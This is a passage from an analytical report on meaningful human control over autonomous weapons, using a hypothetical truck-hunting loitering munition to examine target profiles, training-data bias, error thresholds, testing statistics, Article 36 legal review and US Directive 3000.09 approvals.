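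Tracing raises a different problem, because nobody is in a position to understand how this munition would behave in this valley. The engineer knows that the training data lacks cranes but has never heard of the quarry, while the commander knows about the quarry but not about the training data. The army could therefore fail the condition even with a signed record of every decision. A test report that warned the commander about cranes would fix this, but appointing an officer to take the blame afterwards would not, since that officer lacked the necessary understanding when the decisions were made.

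A weapon can satisfy one condition without the other. Software that no one understands might happen to spare every civilian, which would satisfy tracking but not tracing. A well-informed commander might knowingly launch a crude weapon that ignores bystanders, which would satisfy only tracing. The account therefore draws finer distinctions than a count of stages does. It also explains what is wrong with landmines. Whoever laid a mine may be easy to find, but the mine does not respond to the most important reason for not exploding.

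The condition is unclear because "relevant moral reasons" could mean the reasons that people in the chain actually have or the reasons they ought to have. A weapon that carried out a commander's wish to kill civilians would respond to the commander's reasons, but hardly to moral ones. People in the chain may also disagree, for example when a commander wants to hit the launcher before it fires and a lawyer wants to wait until the car leaves. The condition does not determine which of them the munition should follow. In practice, testers can check the munition's responses only in situations they have thought of.

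The philosopher Steven Umbrello tries to connect these conditions to the way armed forces plan by describing the same system at two "levels of abstraction". The design level contains tracking and tracing. The operational level draws on Merel Ekelhof's work on targeting, which, like Mark Roorda's, places much of human control in the planning before a mission. Umbrello uses Ekelhof's example of a pilot dropping satellite-guided bombs through cloud onto a military compound. Planners have already identified the compound, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the munitions, so the pilot does little except fly within range and authorize the release. Umbrello concludes that control belongs to the military as an organization. Ilse Verdiesen's oversight framework also extends beyond the operator to institutions.

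Umbrello argues that control has gaps when the two levels are disconnected, because planners do not understand the weapon or engineers do not understand the missions, and that even full autonomy need not be a problem if both levels are sound. The bombing example cannot support so strong a conclusion, because its planners had examined a particular compound, whereas an autonomous weapon selects its target after the planners have finished. Umbrello partly concedes this, saying that planning may not be enough to control ground weapons whose surroundings keep changing.

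### Whether any stage is indispensable

All of these accounts give designers as well as operators a part in control. They disagree about whether strong control at one stage can compensate for weak control at another. Roff and Moyes hold that it cannot, and that a person must make a legal judgment on each attack. Horowitz and Scharre require a conscious, informed decision to use the weapon, but not the ability to stop it afterwards. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven require one person who understands the system, and that person could be a designer who never sees a battlefield.

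In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) discuss when people should exercise control and focus on the use of the weapon. Sari (2026), an international lawyer, gives a legal reason for this focus. The duty to verify a target applies to the actual person or object that the weapon selects, and it continues until that target is identified. At launch, the munition over the valley has not yet found a vehicle, so nobody can fully verify one. This is a strong argument against treating verification as complete at activation. It does not by itself prove that a human must complete the verification, and Sari then examines how operators and machines divide the task.

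An account that treats one stage as indispensable can be used to rule out a weapon because of how forces operate it. The GGE's diagram and Trabucco's chain of judgments can't be used this way without a standard from IHL. They are more useful for identifying the people whose decisions an inquiry should examine. Tracking and tracing provide their own standard, but applying it requires evidence about what the weapon responds to and what people knew.

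| Account | Who acts, and when | Main acts of control | Control is absent when | Indispensable stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GGE diagram and 2019 principle | Officials, developers, commanders and operators, at six points | Directing, designing, testing, deploying, using, assessing | Human involvement does not ensure lawful use | None named |
| Horowitz and Scharre | Operators and commanders in use; designers, testers and trainers earlier | Making an informed decision with a controllable weapon | A person fires by reflex, or the weapon is uncontrollable | The decision to use the weapon, with design and training behind it |
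| Roff and Moyes | Designers before war, commanders during it, those who enforce accountability after it | Building a predictable weapon, judging each attack, imposing consequences | A weapon starts a new attack without a human order and legal judgment | Each attack, though the other layers are also necessary |
| iPRAW | Designers, then operators and commanders | Providing and using situational understanding and ways to intervene | Either is missing in design or in use | Both design and use |
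| Trabucco | Developers, commanders and operators | Embedding judgments that affect the weapon's behavior | Human decisions have no effect on behavior; no minimum set | None |
| Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven | At least one person who understands the system, anywhere in the chain | Making the system responsive to moral reasons and its results traceable | Tracking or tracing fails | None |
| Umbrello | Designers, planners and the military as an organization | Matching the weapon's design to the planning of missions | Design and planning come apart | Both design and planning |

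## Judgment in requirements and training data

Suppose the army in the first section wants its loitering munition to attack enemy supply trucks as well as missile launchers. Trucks are harder to recognize as military, because an army and a haulage firm may buy the same model. To turn this request into working software, people have to write a requirement, define a target profile, choose sensors, collect and label pictures, set a threshold and design the operator's screen. Together, these seemingly technical decisions largely determine what the munition will attack.

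### From a request to a target profile

Officers and procurement officials write the requirement, which sets what is worth attacking and how many mistakes the army will accept. Opinio Juris' *Bridging Understandings of the Military AI Lifecycle* (2026) says many of the most consequential decisions for human control are made at this stage, before anyone writes code. If the requirement is vague, engineers have to fill the gaps. A requirement only that software classify 95% of trucks correctly, for example, doesn't specify which trucks, or whether missing a military truck is as bad as attacking a civilian one. In a valley with 20 military trucks and 980 civilian ones, software that labels every truck civilian would be 98% accurate without finding any of the military trucks.

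Engineers and officers then turn the requirement into a target profile, the description that a weapon compares with its sensor readings to find its own targets. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) explains that an artillery crew doesn't need one, because a person chooses the place and time and the shell lands there whatever the target is. Some profiles are crude, such as that of an anti-personnel mine that may explode under any weight above 10 kilograms. Others are narrow, such as the recorded sound of one particular enemy ship. A narrow profile misses targets whose readings differ slightly from the description, while a crude one matches things that nobody meant to attack, so commanders have to be stricter about where they use the weapon. The Patriot criteria that matched a British Tornado in 2003 were too crude.

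Engineers also choose the sensors, within limits on weight and cost, and this choice restricts the distinctions software can later make. A heat sensor can tell a running engine from a cold one, but it can't read the markings on a door. Article 36 imagines a weapon that homes in on any source of engine heat. A commander who wants to destroy armored vehicles launches it over a road that civilians also use. If testers tried the weapon only on armored vehicles, perhaps nobody told the commander that cars also fit its target profile.

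One proposed safeguard is a second profile listing things the weapon must spare, such as ambulances. Article 36 objects that such a list reverses the legal presumption that a person or object is civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, because anyone or anything that doesn't match the list loses protection. The objection is convincing if the list replaces other precautions. If engineers add the list to a strict target profile, it can only make the weapon attack less often, though commanders might also be tempted to use the weapon in busier places.

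### What a label decides

Once the requirement is written, people have to collect and label thousands of pictures to train the system. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) counts the selection of training examples as "prior control", meaning control that people exercise before a moral problem arises. The people who select the examples may be contractors who have never met the officers who wrote the requirement.

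If a weapon attacks whatever resembles the pictures that a contractor labels "military truck", each label serves as a legal judgment as well as a description. Under Additional Protocol I, an object is a military objective only if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and only if destroying it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An army truck that carries only wounded soldiers and displays a red cross is protected, while a bakery's van full of artillery shells may be a lawful target. An old army truck may now belong to a farmer. A picture often shows none of this, and it was taken long before the attack.

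The most that the label can safely mean is "looks like a truck of a type that the enemy army uses". Someone with legal training should decide whether that is enough to justify an attack, and in what surroundings. If nobody does, the army ends up relying on the contractor's guess. Engineers can make this worse. If three contractors disagree about a picture and the engineers keep only the majority's answer, the training data no longer shows that there was any doubt. Labels also go out of date, as the database entry for the Minab school did.

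Some targets are easier to label in training data than others. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* draws on a February 2025 workshop at which 15 experts discussed hypothetical cases. In two of them, a loitering munition recognized buildings by features such as shape, layout and materials. One looked for weapons depots, which are military by nature, and the other for temporary command centers, which are military only because of how people use them. The experts thought that regional building styles could mislead both, but they were more worried about the command centers, because software trained on too little data about local life might mistake a religious gathering for enemy activity.

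The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, reports that armed forces already use autonomous weapons against objectives that are military by nature, such as radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians. It adds that these constraints are loosening.

Labels are least reliable for people. Fighters in many wars wear no uniform, so developers have to rely on proxies, which are indirect signs that someone is a fighter. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (Bruun and Bo, 2025) gives the example of software that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where migrant workers use them. Software that looks for groups of armed men could mistake a hunting party, or wedding guests firing into the air, for fighters.

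Officials used crude proxies for combatant status before AI. Article 36 recalls the suggestion that the United States, when assessing the results of drone strikes, could assume that "military-age" men were combatants. Software trained on such records would learn to treat a man's age and presence near a strike as evidence that he was a fighter.

Lawyers disagree about how specific a target profile must be. SIPRI reports that some experts find very general profiles hard to reconcile with the principle of distinction, which they think requires assessing each target individually. Others think the law gives armed forces broad discretion. SIPRI itself holds that a criterion falls outside this discretion if it is unreasonable and leads to foreseeable, systematic errors. The developers' records therefore matter because they may show which errors somebody had foreseen.

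### Data from the wrong place or time

Software learns whatever features separate the pictures under one label from those under another. If most of the military trucks in the training pictures stood in a desert and most of the civilian ones in a city, it may learn to recognize sand, and then mistake a civilian truck in the desert for a military one. Testers would not notice this if they used pictures from the same collection.

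Bad data can therefore undermine distinction even when every officer wants to obey the law. A commander may intend to strike military trucks with a munition that detects some other feature, one that merely happened to appear with military trucks in the training images. The commander may not be able to guess what that feature is, because what fools a trained model need not look like the target to a person.

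For this reason Moyes (2019) supports prohibiting weapons whose target profiles come from machine learning if commanders do not know the actual characteristics that trigger an attack. Read strictly, this could rule out most modern image recognition, since even its developers often cannot list those characteristics. Article 36's paper on target profiles, also by Moyes, allows a looser reading, in which commanders need not know the exact sensor values provided they understand in practice what the weapon will and will not attack. On that reading, whether such a weapon is acceptable depends largely on whether tests of the finished model can establish what it attacks besides its intended targets.

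Training data can also cause software to miss people. SIPRI gives the example of a model that fails to detect a person in a wheelchair because its training data included no wheelchairs. Another model might estimate how many civilians are present from phone activity and miss those without phones. The main danger is in software that advises commanders, who might approve an attack in the belief that few civilians are nearby. War also makes older data less accurate, because the population changes and civilians change how and where they travel. According to SIPRI, people with disabilities make up about 16% of a population in peacetime but can make up as much as 30% during a conflict.

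SIPRI's experts considered a munition that attacks people but holds off when it detects arms raised above the head. Surrender is hard for such a weapon to recognize because gestures vary between cultures and because surrender is rare enough that developers would have few pictures of it. The experts broadly agreed that no one could lawfully use the weapon against people if it could not recognize local ways of surrendering.

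*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the principle of distinction, define the weapons too broadly and ignore how developers and armed forces handle them. This is a fair reply for many weapons now in service. For example, a shortage of wheelchairs in a training set does not affect a Harpy, which detects only radar signals. The reply is much less reassuring for a munition that searches for trucks on a public road.

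The evidence on training data is limited. SIPRI's work drew on interviews, earlier literature and hypothetical cases, so it shows how bias could cause harm but not how often it does. The Patriot and Minab inquiries are better evidence that broad profiles and outdated labels have led to deaths, but neither traced those deaths to a model's training data.

Developers can reduce the problem by collecting recent data from the place where the army expects to fight, but SIPRI notes that this may require closer surveillance of the people who live there. Buyers can also insist on seeing the training data. Some government representatives told SIPRI that they would never buy a system without access to it, but it is unclear how many governments take that view, and companies often treat such data as a trade secret.

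### The threshold and the traffic

The trained software gives each truck a score. Engineers choose a threshold, and the software flags any truck that scores above it as military. Lowering the threshold makes the software flag more military trucks, but also more civilian ones.

Suppose the software, at the chosen threshold, flags 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags 2% of civilian ones. Engineers test it on 500 of each. It flags 475 military trucks and 10 civilian ones, so about 98% of its flags are right. The army then takes it to the valley, where there are 20 military trucks and 980 civilian ones. It flags 19 military trucks and about 20 civilian ones, so only about half of its flags are right.

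The software is exactly the same in both places. Only the traffic has changed. If there are *m* military and *c* civilian trucks, and the software flags a share *s* of the military ones and a share *f* of the civilian ones, the proportion of flags that are right is

*sm* / (*sm* + *fc*).

A flag multiplies the odds that a truck is military by *s*/*f*, here 95/2, or 47.5. Before any flag, the odds were 1 to 1 in the test but are 1 to 49 in the valley, so a flag there only brings them to about even. Article 36 makes the same point about its heat-seeking weapon. If the weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

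Suppose the engineers raise the threshold, which lowers the two rates to 80% and 0.2%. In the valley, the software now flags 16 military trucks and about 2 civilian ones. Compared with the old threshold, it misses three more military trucks and wrongly flags about 18 fewer civilian ones. Whether that is better depends on what the military trucks are carrying and who is in the civilian ones, which the engineers don't know when they set the threshold.

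The choice of trucks for training and testing matters just as much, because the 2% is an average. Suppose 100 of the civilian trucks in the valley are old army models that farmers bought as surplus, and the software flags 30% of them at the original threshold. The number of wrong flags rises to about 48. If the test set contained no surplus trucks, the reported error rate would still be 2%.

| Trucks present | Threshold | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
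|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 military, 500 civilian | Original | 475 | 10 | 98% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | Original | 19 | about 20 | 49% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian | Stricter | 16 | about 2 | 89% |
| 20 military, 980 civilian, of which 100 are army surplus | Original | 19 | about 48 | 29% |

These figures also assume that the software examines each truck once. A munition that circles for 40 minutes may examine the same truck many times. If errors were independent, a civilian truck with a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged at each look would have an 18% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once in ten looks. Real errors are not independent, since software that misidentifies a truck once will probably do so again, but repeated looks still raise the chance of a mistake.

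An operator who trained on the balanced test set would have seen about one wrong flag in every 49 and could reasonably have concluded that the software is nearly always right. If the operator then approved flags as readily in the valley, the strikes would destroy about as many civilian trucks as military ones. Showing a confidence figure on the screen might not help. If engineers calculated from the balanced test that a flag is 98% reliable, that figure would be correct on the range but far too high in the valley.

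A test report needs to give the false-alarm and miss rates for each type of truck, not just a single accuracy figure. A commander's staff could then estimate the local traffic and calculate how many flags are likely to be wrong.

### Control by design

Designers can also build a weapon in ways that make it easier to control later. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, studied US policy documents from 2012 to 2018 and found two kinds of control. Direct control concerns how far a machine depends on a person, for instance whether an operator can override it, while indirect control concerns how far people can trust the machine to perform as it should. Under "control-by-design", they describe how the Pentagon's 2012 directive relies mainly on careful engineering and realistic tests.

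The directive also provides for direct control. If a weapon cannot complete an engagement as the operator intended, it should request further input from the operator or end the engagement. Engineers could apply this to the munition by setting two score thresholds. The munition would ignore trucks with low scores, attack those with very high scores, and send the operator a picture of any in between. If jamming had cut the link, it would not attack the trucks in between.

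The rule is sensible, but it works only when the software's score reflects the doubt. A surplus army truck might score very high, and the munition would then attack without human approval.

According to Just Security's summary of Trabucco's work, an operator's screen that hides uncertainty or restricts the override can make human intervention more symbolic than real, but one that shows too much can overload the operator. For a flagged truck, it would help to show the picture instead of an icon, along with the age of the intelligence and the share of flags in that area that staff expect to be wrong. This information is of limited use if the operator has no time to look at it. Perry World House's *Designing Lawful Military AI*, citing reports from the war in Gaza, warns that using software to speed up targeting could encourage people to rely on output they have not verified.

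Engineers designing a stop function decide how late the operator can call off an attack, what the munition does next, and what happens if the operator does not answer. In Trabucco's hypothetical incident, the operator's slow response would have killed nobody if the developers had designed the drone to hold fire when it received no answer. Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher, of Britain's defense science laboratory, want designers to include modes that let people intervene and that require their input at specific steps in targeting, according to JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026).

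Designers can choose those steps using team design patterns, which are reusable plans for dividing tasks between people and machines over the course of a mission. In the version that van Diggelen and colleagues propose, people make every moral decision, meaning any decision that affects human values such as safety or privacy. A machine may carry out a moral decision but not make one.

They illustrate this with a surveillance drone. In one pattern, the drone searches an area at low altitude by itself while a person watches. When civilians appear, the person takes over and weighs their privacy against the need for a thorough search. In another pattern, a person decides before the mission that the drone must not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule throughout. Designers can also combine the two, so that a person sets the rule in advance and can still change the plan at the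 last moment.

Each pattern has a weakness. Taking over works only if the person is ready, has enough time and understands the situation. A preset rule works only if the drone can recognize civilians, which again depends on its training data. The Dutch researchers accept that the patterns do not guarantee control, and that the line between making a decision and carrying it out is blurred. A guided torpedo clearly carries out a decision the crew made at launch, but the researchers find it harder to classify an unmanned vessel that attacks whatever it identifies as a threat.

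The truck-hunting munition is more like the vessel. The commander decided to attack military trucks, but an engineer chose the threshold that partly determines whether a particular green truck counts as military. The engineer may not have thought of this as a moral decision.

The Dutch team also tried out some of these ideas with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town after an explosion and searched for victims with unarmed robot dogs. Some soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to approve a large share of the robots' actions. Participants also said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they didn't know what it was doing. The researchers took the soldiers' reluctance to approve so many actions as a reason to put more work into prior control. That is a reasonable design hint, but eight people's sense of control in a simulation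 is weak evidence of how much control they would have in battle.

### What engineers cannot know

One objection is that engineers cannot foresee the battlefield and should not make legal judgments. They do not know how many civilian trucks will be near a target, and they cannot weigh the harm from an attack against a military advantage that nobody has yet identified. SIPRI also questions whether developers can know the relevant details of a place in advance, especially when private companies train general-purpose models that armies later adapt. In *Collaboration without over-reliance*, Bruun and Goussac (2026) think it makes sense to consider IHL at the design stage, but warn that states may rely too much on industry to make their weapons lawful.

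The usual recommendation is that lawyers and commanders join development early. Otherwise, as Trabucco warns, engineers settle legal questions by default. If lawyers first see a munition when it is finished, the army may also have to choose between an expensive redesign and a weapon it can't lawfully use.

Early on, a lawyer can ask what "military truck" means and have the contractors separate ambulances from supply trucks. An officer who has served in the region can point out that farmers there drive old army vehicles. SIPRI also suggests including cultural advisers, who might know how people surrender or what a village wedding looks like from the air.

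The legal scholar Jensen (2020) argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* that the law requires a certain analysis when a weapon selects and attacks a target, but does not require human judgment. Machines may one day do this analysis as well as people or better, in Jensen's view. If Jensen is right, early legal advice becomes more important, because developers would be building the analysis itself.

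The reply addresses the engineers' ignorance of law much better than their ignorance of the battlefield, because a lawyer at a design meeting does not know what next year's traffic will look like either. The whole team can, however, write down its assumptions, such as the truck types in the data, the terrain, the season and the error rates at the chosen threshold. Van Diggelen and colleagues use a similar idea, the "moral operational design domain", for the set of conditions in which a system, as designed, will behave acceptably. Their example of existing practice is Goalkeeper, a naval gun that crews allow to fire by itself only on open water, against fast incoming missiles. For some weapons no such conditions exist, which they treat as equivalent to a ban.

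For Bruun and Bo, one example of low-risk conditions for weapons that use AI is attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians. The valley would not qualify because it has 980 civilian trucks. The developers can record that in the munition's manual, but only a commander can keep the munition out of the valley.

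## Testing, legal review and approval before use

Suppose the engineers have improved the truck-hunting munition and want the army to adopt it. Three groups can still block its adoption: the testers, the lawyers who review it, and the senior officials who approve it for service. The lawyers need the test results, and the officials need both the results and the legal opinion, so a weak test can mislead both groups.

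### How much a clean test record proves

In the United States, the manufacturer and the program office test a weapon during development. The military service's test units then test it in conditions that should resemble combat. They record what it attacked, what it missed and what it left alone. If the results fall short of the requirement, officials can send the weapon back, accept it for narrower uses or cancel it.

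Testers might fly a munition past 300 civilian trucks and find that it attacks none of them. A munition that attacks, on average, one civilian truck in every hundred would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 trials.

The general rule takes a short calculation. If the munition fails with probability *p* in each trial, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5% is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound for large *n* is roughly

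*p* = 3/*n*.

A munition that passes 300 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate near 1%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if the munition fails once.

The bound is an upper limit rather than an estimate, so the true rate may be far lower than the testers have shown. Somebody also has to decide how low the bound should be. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of misclassification per sortie would have meant about four misclassified aircraft over the roughly 41,000 coalition sorties of the 2003 war.

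Few armies could run 30,000 live trials. At ten flights a day they would take more than eight years.

### When the rule stops working

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the weapon stays the same. For example, 300 flights past the same parked truck in the same light are not independent, so they are closer to one trial than to 300.

Resemblance is harder to achieve. Suppose the testers used none of the surplus army trucks that make up about a tenth of the valley's civilian traffic and that the software misidentifies 30% of the time. Their 300 clean trials support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate for the other nine-tenths. Even if that bound is correct, the failure rate across all the valley's civilian trucks could be almost 4%. Three-quarters of those failures would involve the surplus army trucks, so more trials with the same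 test trucks would not reveal them.

Software updates cause a different problem, because an updated munition is strictly a new one that has had no trials. Engineers can repeat the old tests on it, known as regression testing, to catch any mistakes those tests cover. But retraining usually changes numbers throughout a neural network, so engineers who add only pictures of trucks cannot assume that performance on tanks is unchanged. If the army updates the munition every month and runs 100 live trials between updates, the bound for the version in use never falls below 3%.

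Refusing updates would keep the existing test results applicable, but it would also leave in place any mistakes that the engineers already know how to fix. A reasonable tester would count the old version's results as partial evidence about the new one. How much weight to give them depends on how similar the two versions are, which the 3/*n* rule does not measure.

Tests are even less reliable against an enemy who adapts, because the enemy chooses the conditions. A certain tarpaulin pattern might confuse the software in only one of 10,000 random encounters, but once the enemy discovers this, every supply truck may have that tarpaulin within a week. The enemy might also start moving shells in bakery vans, and an army that widened the target profile in response would need new tests with real bakery vans. Testers can ask colleagues to play the enemy and look for such tricks. Finding none is encouraging,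 but it doesn't justify a bound of 3/*n* on the failure rate, because the colleagues didn't choose conditions at random.

In its June 2026 memorandum on military AI, the White House distinguishes reliability, meaning performance without failure under given conditions, from robustness, which includes performance outside the intended conditions. A count of trials without failure is evidence mainly of reliability.

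### The dispute over realistic simulation

A computer can run 30,000 simulated flights much faster than an army can fly real ones, so simulation is an obvious way to run that many tests. The draft text that the GGE discussed in March 2026 referred to testing with "realistic simulations". In Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), Lauren Barnard warned delegates on the campaign's behalf that such tests can only indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave. Barnard argued that more complex systems could not reliably be tested this way, and the campaign believes that many of them could not be under meaningful human control at all.

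Determinism is probably the wrong criterion, because the objection is to complexity. A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input, and a trained network with fixed weights can meet that description. Testers still cannot predict what it will do, because they cannot show it every possible image.

Defenders of simulation can reply that it is good at finding faults. Testers can put dust, jamming and children around a simulated truck, which they could not safely do on a range. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the roboticist Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot, describes recognition software that misidentified a school bus, a motor scooter and a fire truck when images from a 3D simulator showed them in unusual positions. Such positions, like a bus lying on its side, are more common in war than in ordinary traffic.

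Testers can also repeat some simulated flights with real munitions. If the results agree, they have some reason to trust the simulator on flights of that kind. But if the simulator leaves out something that occurs on 1% of real flights, the weapon could fail on every one of those flights even after 30 million simulated runs without a failure.

The campaign's objection therefore holds against citing simulated flights as proof that a complex weapon rarely fails, but it is much weaker against using simulation to find faults before live tests. Live tests have the same defect to a lesser degree, because conditions on a test range also differ from those in war.

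### Legal review under Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Stop Killer Robots reminded the GGE that this is a legal duty and not just good practice. The duty binds the states that have joined the Protocol. The United States has not, but its own policy requires legal reviews.

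The state's own lawyers, usually in the armed forces or the defense ministry, carry out the review. No international body checks their work, and the article doesn't require the state to publish the review. The lawyers need a description of the weapon and its intended use, the target profile, the manuals and the test reports. They ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a specific military objective.

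It is fairly easy to judge whether a rifle is indiscriminate. The lawyers need to know whether the bullet goes where the soldier aims, and the soldier decides whom to aim at. In an AI-enabled munition, software makes part of that decision, so the lawyers have to judge an error rate, and the law doesn't specify an acceptable one. Two careful lawyers could read the same test report and disagree about whether wrongly flagging 2% of civilian trucks as targets makes the weapon indiscriminate.

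Legal reviewers may not have to decide whether the munition is lawful for every possible use. The words "in some or all circumstances" let them find it lawful on an empty desert front but unlawful on a busy road. They can approve it on condition that commanders keep it away from civilian traffic, or reject it if they find no realistic lawful use. Like the engineers, they cannot judge in advance whether a future attack will be proportionate.

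An updated weapon needs another legal review if the update makes it a new weapon. Trabucco's test is whether the update changes the weapon substantially. Adding fuel tankers to a munition's targets clearly calls for another review, while a brighter battery light does not. The test leaves unclear whether retraining the munition on better pictures of the trucks it already targets is a substantial change. Lawyers could reduce this doubt by listing in their original opinion the changes that would require another review, such as a new type of target, a new region or a false-alarm rate above an agreed figure. Even this fails for a munition that keeps learning in the field, because its behaviour may drift away from that of the reviewed version without anyone deciding to change it.

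### Senior approval under Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons adds political and military approval to the tests and the legal review. The 2012 edition neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, a phrase that never appeared in it, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an article from the Washington research institute CSIS. The article called the approval process "incredibly rigorous".

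The 2023 edition of the US Department of Defense directive Autonomy in Weapon Systems requires designers and testers to show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon should also keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, resist tampering and rarely fail in ways that cause unintended attacks. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls. After a software change, testers have to check that the safety features still work.

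Most weapons that can select and engage targets by themselves need two senior reviews. According to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon before formal development. The weapon isn't finished at that point, so they rely on the design, the test plan and a preliminary legal opinion. For the second review, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. By then the officials should have test results, training plans and a completed legal review. They can refuse approval at either review. The Pentagon created a working group to help them, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported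 at the time.

An approved weapon should go back for review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This covers both updates to the weapon and adaptation by the enemy, but someone still has to notice the change and judge it substantial.

Several kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden attacks by engaging objects such as missiles;
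- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in a similar way;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, against equipment.

These weapons still need testing and legal review. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that the directive does not apply to mines, cyber weapons or unguided munitions, or to the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in using armed drones.

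Under the exemptions, whether a weapon needs the senior reviews depends a good deal on the operator's position in the loop. The truck-hunting munition is exempt from them if it waits for an operator to approve each target, even if its training data is poor and its screen is confusing. Patriot would probably be exempt too, because it is a supervised system that defends bases.

Even the boundary of the semi-autonomous class is uncertain. The class includes weapons that attack a "specific target group" chosen by an operator. Just Security gives the hypothetical example of a drone swarm that a brigade sends against a tank formation 20 minutes after spotting it. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. It is unclear whether a semi-autonomous swarm may then hunt for them one by one. If a program office can describe such a hunt as semi-autonomous, it can avoid the reviews.

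The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews for an urgent military need, but not the legal review. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of Congress within 30 days of any waiver, describing the weapon and giving the waiver's reason and expected duration. An earlier act requires yearly reports to those committees, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon, so the public cannot tell how often officials reject one.

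The Pentagon did not revise the directive in 2025. The White House's 90-day deadline for an update passed on September 3, 2026, and the Pentagon does not seem to have made a new edition public since. A week after the White House order, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, worried that a hurried revision could compress testing or limit human judgment. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defense bill that would write the existing review process into law, set criteria for testing and create a database of failures and near misses. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, judged the bill's prospects uncertain, and the House version left more to the Pentagon.

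### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The quality of the reviews depends on the test results that senior officials receive, and the Pentagon has sharply reduced the office that checks those results. Congress created that office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. The armed services do most of the testing, and DOT&E oversees them and reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress.

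In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to drop any function that the law did not require and to shrink to 30 civilian posts. The memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), argued that redundant work was slowing the delivery of weapons. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, shows what happened to the office:

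| Measure | Before | After the order | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, all areas | 89 | 30 | 45 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare posts | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Weapon programs on the oversight list | 265 (fiscal 2024) | 173 (fiscal 2025) | not given |

Other counts of the original staff differ. In a letter (U.S. Senate, 2026), members of both houses' armed services committees cite 126 authorized posts from the same audit and put the budget cut at almost 80%. Liang reports a cut of two-thirds in the latest budget request.

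According to the letter, some staff also had to take on more programs, or programs in fields they did not know. For about two months they could not properly use a central store of test data because the order had ended a contractor's support. The auditors concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls". They also worried that the services might be using fast-track acquisition to avoid some testing. Only 15 of about 110 programs on one such track were on the office's list. By the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

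None of this shows that a faulty autonomous weapon has reached troops. GAO found that several factors had shortened the oversight list, so staff cuts may not explain all of the fall. Former officials said in Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) that the cuts might weaken the office's second opinions without affecting safety. But a second opinion matters more for software that recognizes targets than for a gun, where a failure such as a jam is obvious. Someone outside the program is more likely to question gaps in the test set, such as the absence of surplus army trucks.

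Checks after deployment also look limited. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of ten officials, each from a different military AI project, including some that identify targets automatically. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so this could change. If nobody monitors a weapon in use, nobody will notice if its error rate rises, and the testers and lawyers will have no reason to review it again.

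### Certification in place of control at the point of use

Cummings thinks human control should depend mainly on decisions made before a weapon is used. In 2019 she proposed replacing the demand for meaningful human control with one for "meaningful human certification", arguing that people under pressure are poor at the targeting decisions campaigners want to reserve for them. In 1994 two US fighter pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people aboard. One investigation counted 130 human errors behind the accident.

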